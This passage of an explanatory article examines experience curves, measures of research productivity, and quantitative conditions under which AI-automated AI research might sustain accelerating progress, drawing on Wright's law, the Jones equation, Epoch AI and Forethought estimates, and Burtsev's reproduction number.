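E(this month) = δ · E(last month) + planes built last month

With δ = 1, the stock of experience is cumulative production. The monthly estimate of δ was 0.96, so about 61% (0.96¹²) of a given stock of experience would survive a year. The model also allowed for a new version of the plane, with a shorter fuselage, for which past experience was about 70% as useful. Allowing for both forgetting and the new version explained the fall in labour per plane and the later rise. The learning rate was 36% for each doubling of the remaining experience, rather than each doubling of all planes ever built.

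Good or bad luck in production could have affected Lockheed's later orders, so Benkard used instrumental variables such as the oil price, world economic output and the price of aluminium. Large changes in output provided a stronger test. If output is steady, experience approaches 1/(1 − δ) months of production, or 25 months' worth when 96% of experience is retained each month (δ = 0.96), and costs level off. Before that point, the cost curve looks much like an ordinary learning curve. Benkard notes that smooth data might fit 20% learning with no forgetting just as well as 25% learning with 5% forgetting. Telling the two apart requires a large swing in output.

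Other researchers doubt that forgetting was the cause. Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked as economists at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, examined other problems on aircraft production lines. Clement (2011) reports in *Is forgetting a problem?* that they added strikes, parts shortages and the grounding of aircraft already in service to their analysis. Groundings mattered because airlines sometimes took spare parts from unfinished planes. These factors explained the costs of the company's MD-80 very well. For the L-1011, they had to use a substitute measure of parts shortages, but again found a much smaller role for forgetting.

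The wartime shipyards were another prominent example of forgetting. Using better archival data, Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found much less forgetting than earlier studies had reported, and possibly none. Benkard did not expect forgetting everywhere and suggested that it might matter most where production depends heavily on labour and many workers leave. Lockheed's union contract added to the turnover, since one job opening could lead to as many as ten people changing positions.

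Leaving out the shipyards' equipment made learning look stronger, while leaving out Lockheed's parts shortages may have made forgetting look stronger. To test for forgetting, a researcher therefore needs uneven output and a detailed record of what else changed when output did, ideally including staff turnover.

### Forecasts with error bands

A researcher can also judge an experience curve by its forecasts. As the contest between formulas showed, a single forecast is not very informative unless one knows how large an error to expect. In their study of 51 technologies, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues developed a way to calculate the expected error in advance. They estimated the curve from past yearly changes and forecast later costs with a range of likely errors. The method worked reasonably well when they compared that range with what happened.

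Two things make a forecast wrong. Costs receive new random shocks every year, and the estimated exponent is itself uncertain. If the shocks are independent and the true exponent stays constant, the variance of the error after T years is

σ² · (T + F²/P)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock. F is the total growth of cumulative production over the forecast period, and P is the sum of the squared yearly growth rates in the past data. (All growth rates and errors here are on a logarithmic scale.) The T term comes from new shocks, and F²/P comes from the uncertain exponent.

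Suppose production grew by 15% in each of the past ten years and yearly shocks are typically 10%. If production keeps growing at 15%, the typical forecast error after five years is 10% × √7.5, or about 27%. If growth doubles to 30%, the typical error rises to about 39%. Faster growth would therefore help to separate learning from time, but it also makes the forecast less reliable.

We can use the formula to work out how long a test would take. In the earlier example of three industries, doubling the growth of production made cost fall by 12% a year if only learning mattered and by 6% a year if only time did, so after five years the predictions would be 30% apart. With yearly shocks of 10%, the typical error would be about 39% for the experience curve and 27% for the time trend, so five years of doubled growth would probably not be enough to show which prediction was right. With yearly shocks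 of 3%, the typical errors would be about 12% and 8%, and five years would usually be enough.

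## How fast does research get harder, and how is that measured?

Research effort can play the same role at an AI laboratory as production does in a factory. What gets cheaper is a given level of capability, and its cost is the training compute needed to reach it. To see the connection, take the Jones equation with λ = 1, so that doubling research effort doubles progress:

dA/dt = L · A^(1−β)

Dividing by A^(1−β) and adding up over time gives

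A^β/β = R

where R is cumulative research effort. (This ignores the level of A at the start, which matters less as A grows.) Algorithmic efficiency is therefore proportional to R^(1/β), and 1/β is r when λ = 1. The compute needed, c, is the inverse of A, so

c = a · R^(−r)

This is Wright's law, with research in place of production and r in place of b. If r is 1, each doubling of cumulative research halves the compute needed, which is a learning rate of 50%. An r of 0.8 corresponds to a learning rate of 43%, and an r of 1.4 to 62%. When λ is below 1, the match is not exact, but the slope is still r as long as effort grows at a steady rate.

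Nordhaus's bias also applies here. Suppose efficiency also rises by h a year for reasons unrelated to the effort a researcher has counted, and this effort grows by g a year. The estimate of r is then too high by h/g. With a true r of 0.8, effort growing by 50% a year and an outside contribution of 15% a year, the estimate would be 1.1, and a fading loop would look like an accelerating one. Reverse causality is also likely, since promising results attract researchers and money much as lower prices attract buyers.

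Forethought cites experience curves to support this formula, and gives transistors and solar panels as examples where research spending also grew exponentially. But as with factories, two unrelated steady trends would produce the same pattern, so these examples are weak evidence that research caused the improvement. Forethought accepts that the relationship might be an artefact.

### Research productivity outside AI

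The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the research improves, divided by the number of effective researchers, which they calculate by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If λ is 1, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β).

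The number of transistors on a computer chip grew by about 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, but the number of researchers needed to maintain that pace rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold. In farming, research effort on each crop also rose much faster than yields. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life saved, and found that the productivity of research on heart disease and various cancers had fallen by factors of 1.2 to 25.3. Across the American economy as a whole, research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate.

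The 18-fold fall in research productivity has to be compared with the amount of progress over the same period. Research effort on chips doubled about four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so r is roughly 5, far above the threshold of 1. Forethought cites similar figures from earlier work on the price of computing, about 7 over the long run and 5 for the chips used in AI. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate of β is 3.1 when λ is 1, so r is only 0.32. Research became harder in both cases, but the difficulty grew faster than the results only in the economy as a whole.

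### Objections to these figures

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object first to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. Based on the same transistor counts, chip researchers became 18 times less productive if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but about 64,000 times more productive if each idea adds a fixed number. Bloom and colleagues use percentages for chips and crops but switch to years of life for medicine, because life expectancy has risen in roughly a straight line. Guzey and colleagues reply that choosing the unit to fit the historical pace makes output look constant, so measured productivity has to fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

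Their invented example shows how much the choice of units matters. A fixed number of researchers raises wheat yields by 3% a year in 1970 and by 2% a year in 2010. Measured in percentage growth, the researchers' productivity has fallen by a third. Measured in bushels per acre, it has risen by 80%, because 2% of the much larger 2010 yield is more wheat than 3% of the 1970 yield.

In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and colleagues say their claim is about exponential growth. If exponential growth in research produces only linear gains, they argue, then exponential growth is certainly getting harder to achieve. Guzey and colleagues accept that the unit does not matter for this narrower claim, which is the one that matters for AI. A 10% gain in efficiency lets a fixed stock of chips run 10% more AI researchers, so percentages are the right unit however an "idea" is defined.

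Guzey and colleagues' objections to the inputs are harder to answer. The 18-fold rise includes all research at the main chip companies, even work on other products. Bloom and colleagues' own narrower count gives an 8-fold rise. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that half of the remaining work went into other uses of semiconductors, that talented people left for software and the average chip researcher had a quarter as many ideas, and that ageing companies became half as effective. Under these assumptions, chip research became twice as easy. They present this as a hypothetical exercise and consider it extremely unlikely that the research needed per doubling really stayed constant. Their objections therefore cast doubt on how much harder chip research has become, but not on whether it has become harder. Each correction would also raise r for chips, to about 7 if the 8-fold count is used.

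The figure for the whole economy is less reliable because Bloom and colleagues measure progress by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. In the United States, it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip went from 3,500 to 134,000 and the yields of four major crops rose by an average of 16%. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although real income per person had doubled. Recessions and badly allocated resources also affect total factor productivity, so it is a poor guide to how quickly researchers make discoveries.

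### Ways of estimating r

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares several ways of estimating r from data. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. This method needs only these two growth rates, and it is exact when both series grow exponentially in line with the Jones equation.

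Dividing a project's rate of progress by the growth rate of its yearly effort overstates r when yearly effort grows more slowly than cumulative effort, as it often does in a young project. In the extreme case, where yearly effort doesn't grow at all, the project would still improve because cumulative effort would keep rising, but the calculation would divide by zero and make r infinite.

With more data, a researcher can use regression to estimate λ and β separately:

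log(growth rate of A) = constant − β · log A + λ · log L

The regression estimates λ and β by comparing periods that differ in research effort (L) and past progress (A). If growth is faster when effort is higher, λ is large, and if growth slows as A rises, β is large. But the logarithm of a growth rate is undefined when efficiency stands still or falls. Worse, if A and L both grow exponentially, their logarithms rise together and the regression can recover only the ratio r. American productivity and research effort have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data separate λ from β about as well as three independent observations would.

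Their preferred method adds random shocks to the Jones equation. Research effort raises efficiency on average, and the shocks push it above or below that trend. The researcher then finds the values of λ and β that make the observed history most likely. The method can handle years in which productivity falls, and a version with occasional large jumps can handle breakthroughs. It also requires assumptions about the shocks, and the estimate of r changes substantially depending on whether researchers working at the same time are assumed to share the same good or bad luck.

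For the American economy, this method gives an r of about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06, close to Bloom and colleagues' figure. But that precision depends on assuming that research effort has some positive effect. When Erdil and colleagues tested this assumption, they could not reject the possibility that λ is zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that the measured effort had no effect on productivity. They think this strengthens Guzey and colleagues' criticisms.

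### Estimates for software

The best data on software come from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved continually since 2013. Its developers measure how much stronger each new version plays. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, which gave them 255 measurements of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day to check proposed changes.

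Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing one by the other gives an r of 2.4. The full model gives 0.83, which reverses the conclusion about acceleration, though the standard error of 0.15 means an r slightly above 1 remains possible. Unlike in the American data, effort had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.004), partly because testing did not rise in step with efficiency. The evidence is still modest because developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, and Erdil and colleagues found no good instrument to correct for this. The number of tests also depends on the computers available to run them, so it measures experiment compute as much as human work.

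For four other fields, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They started with possible values for r from 0.03 to 37, then narrowed that range for each field using its average rate and the number of people publishing in it.

| Field | Ratio of growth rates | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2.4 | 0.83 | about 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
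| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

(The range for chess is calculated from its standard error. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with many linear constraints.)

Only the range for logic solvers lies entirely above 1, and its data may be the least reliable. Erdil and colleagues inferred the rate of progress from an earlier paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and from a two-year doubling time for hardware. The ratio in the table implies that the number of authors grew by only about 8% a year, compared with about 64% in computer vision. The h/g bias is larger when effort grows slowly. If ideas from neighbouring fields raised efficiency by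 10% a year, they would add 1.2 to the ratio for logic solvers but less than 0.2 for computer vision.

The estimate of r also depends on whose work is counted as research effort. In chess, one could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. Small groups at the start of a new field often grow much faster than the field around them, and faster growth in measured effort gives a lower r. Erdil and colleagues often found that no available measure of effort clearly improved on a model that left effort out, so they could not use the data to choose among the measures.

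In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI, the research organisation where all three worked, puts most weight on the chess result because the data are best, but finds it very plausible that r is above 1 for software in general. It does not consider the results strong evidence that software could accelerate by itself, since hardware was improving throughout. The figures for computer vision and reinforcement learning also measure savings in training compute and training data, while the simple loop depends on the computation needed to run an AI researcher, which may fall at a different rate.

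### Applying the estimates to AI

Forethought starts from the same estimates and reaches a more optimistic figure for r. It considers computer vision, at 1.4, the most relevant of the five fields, and reports that a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI found r to be at least as high for language models. Forethought then adjusts r upward for two reasons. First, it thinks that improvements made after the main training run and ways of making models run faster, which add to the savings from better training, might raise r by up to a factor of two. Second, it thinks that new abilities not captured by any efficiency measure might double r again. Its best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

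These adjustments are judgements, and they apply only to the output. If researchers were moving quickly into the work that produced the additional gains, the effort behind those gains would also have grown faster than the number of vision researchers, and r would rise by less. Forethought makes one large adjustment in the other direction. Past researchers had more computing power to experiment with every year, so for a world in which hardware stays constant, Forethought lowers the range to 0.5–2, which includes values on both sides of the threshold.

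Cunningham and colleagues include computing power in research effort. They propose measuring the growth of effort as the average growth rate of its inputs, weighted by how much laboratories spend on each. In the data they collected, the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, slightly faster than staff. The shares of spending are unknown, so they assume that total effort tripled every year. Efficiency also tripled every year in the estimate they use, so r equals 1, which is the threshold.

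Because efficiency and effort both enter as logarithms, r is sensitive to what a researcher counts as effort, as in the Liberty ship problem. If efficiency tripled every year and effort consisted only of staff, whose number doubled, r would be ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. If effort consisted only of chips, r would be about 0.92.

### How fast algorithms improve

The usual figure for AI, a threefold gain each year, comes from 2024 work by Anson Ho and colleagues. It covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Forethought reports the uncertainty as a doubling time of 5 to 14 months, so the true rate could be 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. If effort tripled every year, that range alone would put r between 0.5 and 1.5.

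Newer estimates are further apart. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2025 estimate of 3.5-fold a year and a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year, both for the whole process of building a model and not only pretraining. They also cite 2025 work in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the rate for pretraining depends on the size of the training run. The last column of the table shows the value of r that each rate would imply if research effort tripled every year.

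| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small scale (2025) | ×1.5 | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, frontier scale (2025) | ×2.5 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining (2024) | ×3 | 1.00 |
| Whole process (2025) | ×3.5 | 1.14 |
| Whole process (2026) | ×10 | 2.10 |

Effort may have accelerated too, in which case the assumption about effort no longer holds and the tenfold figure does not settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding systems internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. A high recent rate of progress therefore needs to be divided by the growth in effort over the same period, which nobody outside the laboratories can calculate.

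Researchers also disagree about what these figures measure. They usually calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement in capability that growth in training compute does not explain. Economists calculate total factor productivity similarly, so the criticism that it mixes innovation with everything else also applies here. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If laboratories paid for much of that data, their spending on it should count as research effort, and leaving it out would overstate r.

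Gundlach and colleagues' finding challenges a more basic assumption of the standard calculation, that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. If it saves far more in a large run, part of what looks like progress in algorithms comes from having enough compute to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence against this assumption conclusive, but one of their own figures fits awkwardly with that conclusion. The 700-fold saving in training a model as good as GPT-2 works out at about 2.5-fold a year, even though GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

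If, for example, efficiency triples every year while research effort grows 2.2-fold, r is ln 3/ln 2.2, or about 1.4. If AI did all the research and λ were 1, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 18% less time than the one before. But if a third of the gain, measured in logarithms, came from the larger scale of training, algorithms alone would have raised efficiency about 2.1-fold a year. That would make r about 0.93, and each doubling would take 5% longer than the one before. Successive doublings take longer whenever scale accounts for more than 28% of the gain. A third is not an extreme assumption, because in Gundlach and colleagues' figures, progress at small scale is less than half as fast as at the frontier on the same logarithmic measure.

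What would happen if compute stopped growing is less clear. Laboratories would still have their largest existing clusters, so the small-scale rate is probably too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected more compute every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they would look for algorithms that work well within it, and might find many that nobody has tried. Forethought raises the opposite possibility, that each increase in scale gave researchers a new set of easy improvements, in which case r at a fixed scale would be lower than any historical estimate. To find out, laboratories would have to measure the same algorithmic improvements at several sizes of training run, year after year.

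## How strong must the feedback be before acceleration sustains itself?

While laboratories still depend on people and experiment compute, r must exceed a threshold higher than 1 for AI research to have compounding returns, so even a precise estimate of r would not settle whether it has them today. Cunningham and colleagues calculate this threshold and use public figures to roughly estimate how far AI laboratories are from it.

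### The condition

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency (A) rises by 1%, and that AI capability rises by q% as a result. Research effort rises by p% for each 1% of extra capability, so it rises by p · q% in all. In the Jones equation, the extra effort raises the speed of progress, dA/dt, by λ · p · q%, and the higher level of A changes it by a further (1 − β)%. For the percentage growth rate of A to rise, dA/dt has to rise by more than the 1% that A itself gained:

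λ · p · q + (1 − β) > 1

Moving 1 − β to the other side leaves λ · p · q > β, and dividing by β gives

r · p · q > 1

Acceleration sustains itself only if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the returns to research (r), the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, and the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. When AI does all the research in the simple model, the product of the two elasticities, p · q, is 1, so r must exceed 1. If p · q is only 0.5, r must exceed 2.

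Researchers can estimate r from the growth rates of efficiency and research effort, though this is difficult. To estimate q, they can compare the capability of models trained with different amounts of compute, assuming that a better algorithm has the same effect as more compute. The hardest factor to estimate is p. Ideally, a laboratory would randomly assign some research teams a more capable model than others and compare how much research the teams completed. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on p, because existing studies of how much AI helps researchers do not report the AI's capability in a usable form.

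### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. In Epoch AI's data, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. They express this rate as q = 6.5, the number of points gained when compute grows 2.7-fold. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points as doubling compute. They use their estimate of 1 for r.

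When r is 1, doubling research effort doubles efficiency, which adds 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points then more than double research effort, which requires effort to grow by more than about 15% per point, as a continuous rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching models would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach that threshold.

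To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model, reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a doubling every 8 points, or about 9% a point. The condition requires a doubling every 4.5 points, so r · p · q is roughly 0.56.

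Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but they think p is rising. For example, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points can hide such a rise. If the first 8 points had raised productivity by only 20%, the last 8 would have raised it 3.3-fold, or about 15% a point, almost exactly the threshold.

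### How fragile the numbers are

Plausible changes to the inputs reverse the result. The threshold is inversely proportional to r, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year while effort tripled, each point would have to add only 7%, and the estimated 9% would be enough. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold instead, each point would have to add 18%. At the estimated 9%, the loop would sustain itself if r were above about 1.8. Tadepalli lists an estimate of r for language models of 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21.

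The value of q is also uncertain. If better algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, the figure of 4.5 points per doubling measures only the effect of compute.

As an average over the period, 9% is more likely to be too high than too low. It relies on people's impressions of their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only human work, while research effort includes experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour also accounted for a third of research effort, quadrupling labour would raise effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% a point. Staff may also get more from AI partly because laboratories now run much more of it, whereas p should include only the effect of greater capability.

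A laboratory's budget can be used to check the strength of the feedback without relying on anyone's impressions. If a laboratory spends its money well, the last dollar spent on each input produces the same amount of research. An input's share of the budget then equals its elasticity, so if a tenth of the research budget goes on running AI systems, 1% more AI labour adds 0.1% to research effort. Older estimates, which combine two studies of different tasks and models, suggest that one ECI point has about the same effect as 15–30% more AI labour. To reach the 15% threshold, a laboratory would therefore have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI. No laboratory publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it was probably still low compared with salaries and experiments.

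### Tasks that AI cannot speed up

The condition describes the loop at one moment, and p can rise or fall. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models research as many tasks whose combined output is a kind of average in which the weakest tasks count most, so great skill at some tasks may not help much. (The Jones equation comes from a different economist, Charles Jones.)

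If machines already do the tasks that account for a third of research spending, and they become infinitely good at them, progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast in Benjamin Jones's main example. Finishing those tasks instantly makes research 1.5 times as fast, and moving the money saved to the remaining tasks gives another factor of 1.5.

Widening the range of tasks has a much larger effect. If infinitely capable AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, progress could become 4 times as fast, and if it took over 90% of them, 225 times as fast. For a tenfold acceleration, AI would have to take over about half of those tasks, however good it was at them.

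These numbers depend on how strongly the weak tasks hold back the rest. Jones relies on a 2019 study that estimated this for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but it compared people on research teams, not machines. Economics provides historical evidence of the effect, since a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet the field has not sped up nearly as much. Jones thinks software design could be an exception because thinking is nearly all of the work. AI research is a borderline case because it produces software but has to test it on expensive chips.

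Tadepalli's calibration suggests that AI may be taking over tasks quickly enough to escape this limit. In that model, the returns have to exceed 1 both for the range of tasks AI can do and for the amount of AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply.

Tadepalli measures the range of tasks by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work it could not do before. After removing the part of this trend that came from growing compute, Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for the amount of AI labour.

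The amount of AI labour is therefore more likely to limit the loop. It was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations that drew inputs at random from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as the probability of an explosion. The lengths of METR's tasks may be a poor guide to real research, and the model leaves out experiment compute.

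### Can labour replace experiment compute?

With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing them more carefully, or by running small ones and extrapolating. But if every promising idea eventually needs a large test, extra researchers will have to wait for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly research depends on having both researchers and chips.

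Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to supply one. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labour changes when their relative price changes by 1%. They also worked out what it would mean for the loop once AI could replace any human researcher:

- If the elasticity is above 1, AI labour can replace compute well enough that the loop only needs r to exceed 1.
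- If it is exactly 1, r times labour's share of research spending has to exceed 1. Whitfill has cited a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Labour's share would then be 41%, and r would have to exceed 2.4.
- If it is below 1, compute sets a ceiling on research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as A rose, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible.

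The estimate uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the laboratories used more of it per employee. The size of that shift implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which progress depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. Each such experiment needs more compute as models grow. From the same data, they now estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

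The data cannot show which model is right. If the first model were correct, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed its estimate, yet the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. But training compute rose over the same years as computing became cheaper, so their effects are hard to separate with only 27 observations. Nordhaus had a similar problem when he added a time trend to an experience curve.

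The measure of research compute is weaker still. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures, so they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, even though that number is one of the two inputs in the second model. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

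The first model's estimate is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculated the price of compute another way, the elasticity fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. Whitfill also notes that the elasticity may change over time. Progress could accelerate while labour can still replace compute, then fizzle out once it no longer can.

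A shortage of data could limit the loop by reducing how much better algorithms improve capability. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might be able to produce more of the data that laboratories use in later stages of training, such as tasks for models to practise on. They also cite Anson Ho and colleagues, who argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, a shortage would matter less.

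### Temporary spurts and narrow acceleration

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI repeatedly halves the compute that process needs, total compute falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25. Overall efficiency rises by 33%, then 20%, then 11%, and in total it can never more than double. r · p · q could exceed 1 early on, but the acceleration would end unless AI also began to improve the other process.

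METR has seen AI run out of easy improvements in this way. In a test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. METR estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and returns to that spending diminished much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run, and METR based its estimate of the human cost on interviews with contributors.

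Acceleration could also be limited to some kinds of ability. The loop depends only on the abilities that AI research uses, and many of those involve work that is easy to check. For instance, a program can measure whether a model trains faster, but judging whether a research direction is worth pursuing takes much longer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think "narrow" capabilities in software, games and mathematics might accelerate first, while "broad" capabilities in messier work improve slowly.

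In the narrow case, the condition stays the same, but p and q refer only to the abilities that help AI research. Broad capabilities accelerate too only if gains in algorithmic efficiency keep carrying over to them and that effect doesn't weaken too quickly. Narrow progress could improve broad capabilities if, for example, an AI system found a method that let models learn from far fewer examples. A single index such as the ECI can hide the difference between narrow and broad progress, because it gives one score to abilities that may be improving at different speeds.

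### Burtsev's reproduction number

During an epidemic, the reproduction number is the number of new infections that each infection causes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

R = χ · a / σ

The recursive gain, a, is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. Only a fraction of that gain, χ (chi), carries through testing, training and deployment to the next system. The hardening rate, σ (sigma), is how much the same improvement lowers research productivity by using up easier ideas. If a is 0.5, χ is 0.8 and σ is 0.3, then R = aχ/σ = 1.33, and each improvement leads to a larger one.

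A highly autonomous AI system can still have a low χ if much of its work fails tests or has to wait for them, and χ can be high with people involved as long as they check and adopt the AI's work efficiently.

Burtsev's threshold is closely related to that of Cunningham and colleagues. If progress is measured by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, the hardening rate is β and the realised feedback, χ · a, is λ · p · q. Dividing the feedback by the hardening rate gives r · p · q, so the rough calibration above corresponds to an R of 0.56.

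Progress can be fast while R is below 1. In Burtsev's basic model, doubling a laboratory's staff and chips doubles the speed of progress but leaves R unchanged, because it speeds up feedback and hardening equally. Feedback too weak to raise R above 1 can also matter a good deal. Using invented settings, Burtsev simulated progress towards two milestones representing artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. AI reached them after 24 and 96 years without feedback, and after about 21 and 74 years with weak feedback that never took R above 1.

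Crossing the threshold, on the other hand, may be invisible at first. Close to it, an extra improvement grows at a yearly rate of approximately

v · σ · (R − 1) / (1 + v · σ · R · τ)

where v is the current speed of progress and τ (tau) is the delay before an improvement feeds back into research. Suppose that v · σ is 1 per year, which is about right if efficiency triples every year and β is 0.9, and that the delay is half a year. When R is 1.05, the effect of an extra improvement grows by about 3% a year and takes 21 years to double. At an R of 1.5, it doubles in about 2.4 years. Benchmark scores would be unlikely to reveal the slower of these for a long time.

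In another of Burtsev's simulations, R rises slightly above 1 but falls back well before AI reaches the first milestone, because research has become harder. The brief crossing never looks like a take-off, but AI still reaches the milestone after about 13 years instead of 24. A new kind of model or training method could make research easier and push R above 1 again.

The delay also limits how fast improvements can build on one another. However much research a laboratory does, the growth rate cannot exceed ln(R)/τ. With an R of 1.5 and a delay τ of half a year, the effect of an extra improvement takes at least ten months to double. Ord shows that growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed delay if each cycle multiplies capability by more than the last.

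Laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none of them does so alone. Suppose that each improvement at one of two identical laboratories leads to a further improvement 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory. It also leads to one 0.4 times as large at the other, through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each laboratory's own R is 0.7, but every improvement leads to 1.1 times as much improvement in total, so the pair is above the threshold. For more laboratories with unequal links, Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix and calculates its largest eigenvalue, which must exceed 1 for the group to cross the threshold.

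In one simulation, three laboratories that were each below the threshold but shared a lot took 2.8 years to get from the first milestone to the second. Three secretive laboratories, the strongest of which started exactly at the threshold, took 6.1 years despite putting more effort into research. Nobody has measured how much improvements at one AI laboratory help the others. But Irwin and Klenow found that memory-chip makers gained more experience in total from other firms' production than from their own, so a study of one laboratory could miss much of the feedback.

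### Revenue and chips

These calculations hold the stock of chips fixed, so they leave out the loops in which better models bring in money for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of these loops to that of the research loop, and the total must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. The loops together can therefore be strong enough even if each is too weak alone. Because chips are then part of the feedback, a test that holds them fixed would miss this kind of acceleration.

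In the rough calibration, the research loop contributes 0.56, so the other loops would have to contribute 0.44 for acceleration to sustain itself. Spending on training compute alone would supply that if each extra ECI point raised the money available for it by about 7%. The required increase would be smaller if laboratories also bought chips for experiments. Laboratories' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but nobody knows how much of that growth comes from greater capability. Much of their spending also depends on investors' expectations rather than current revenue.

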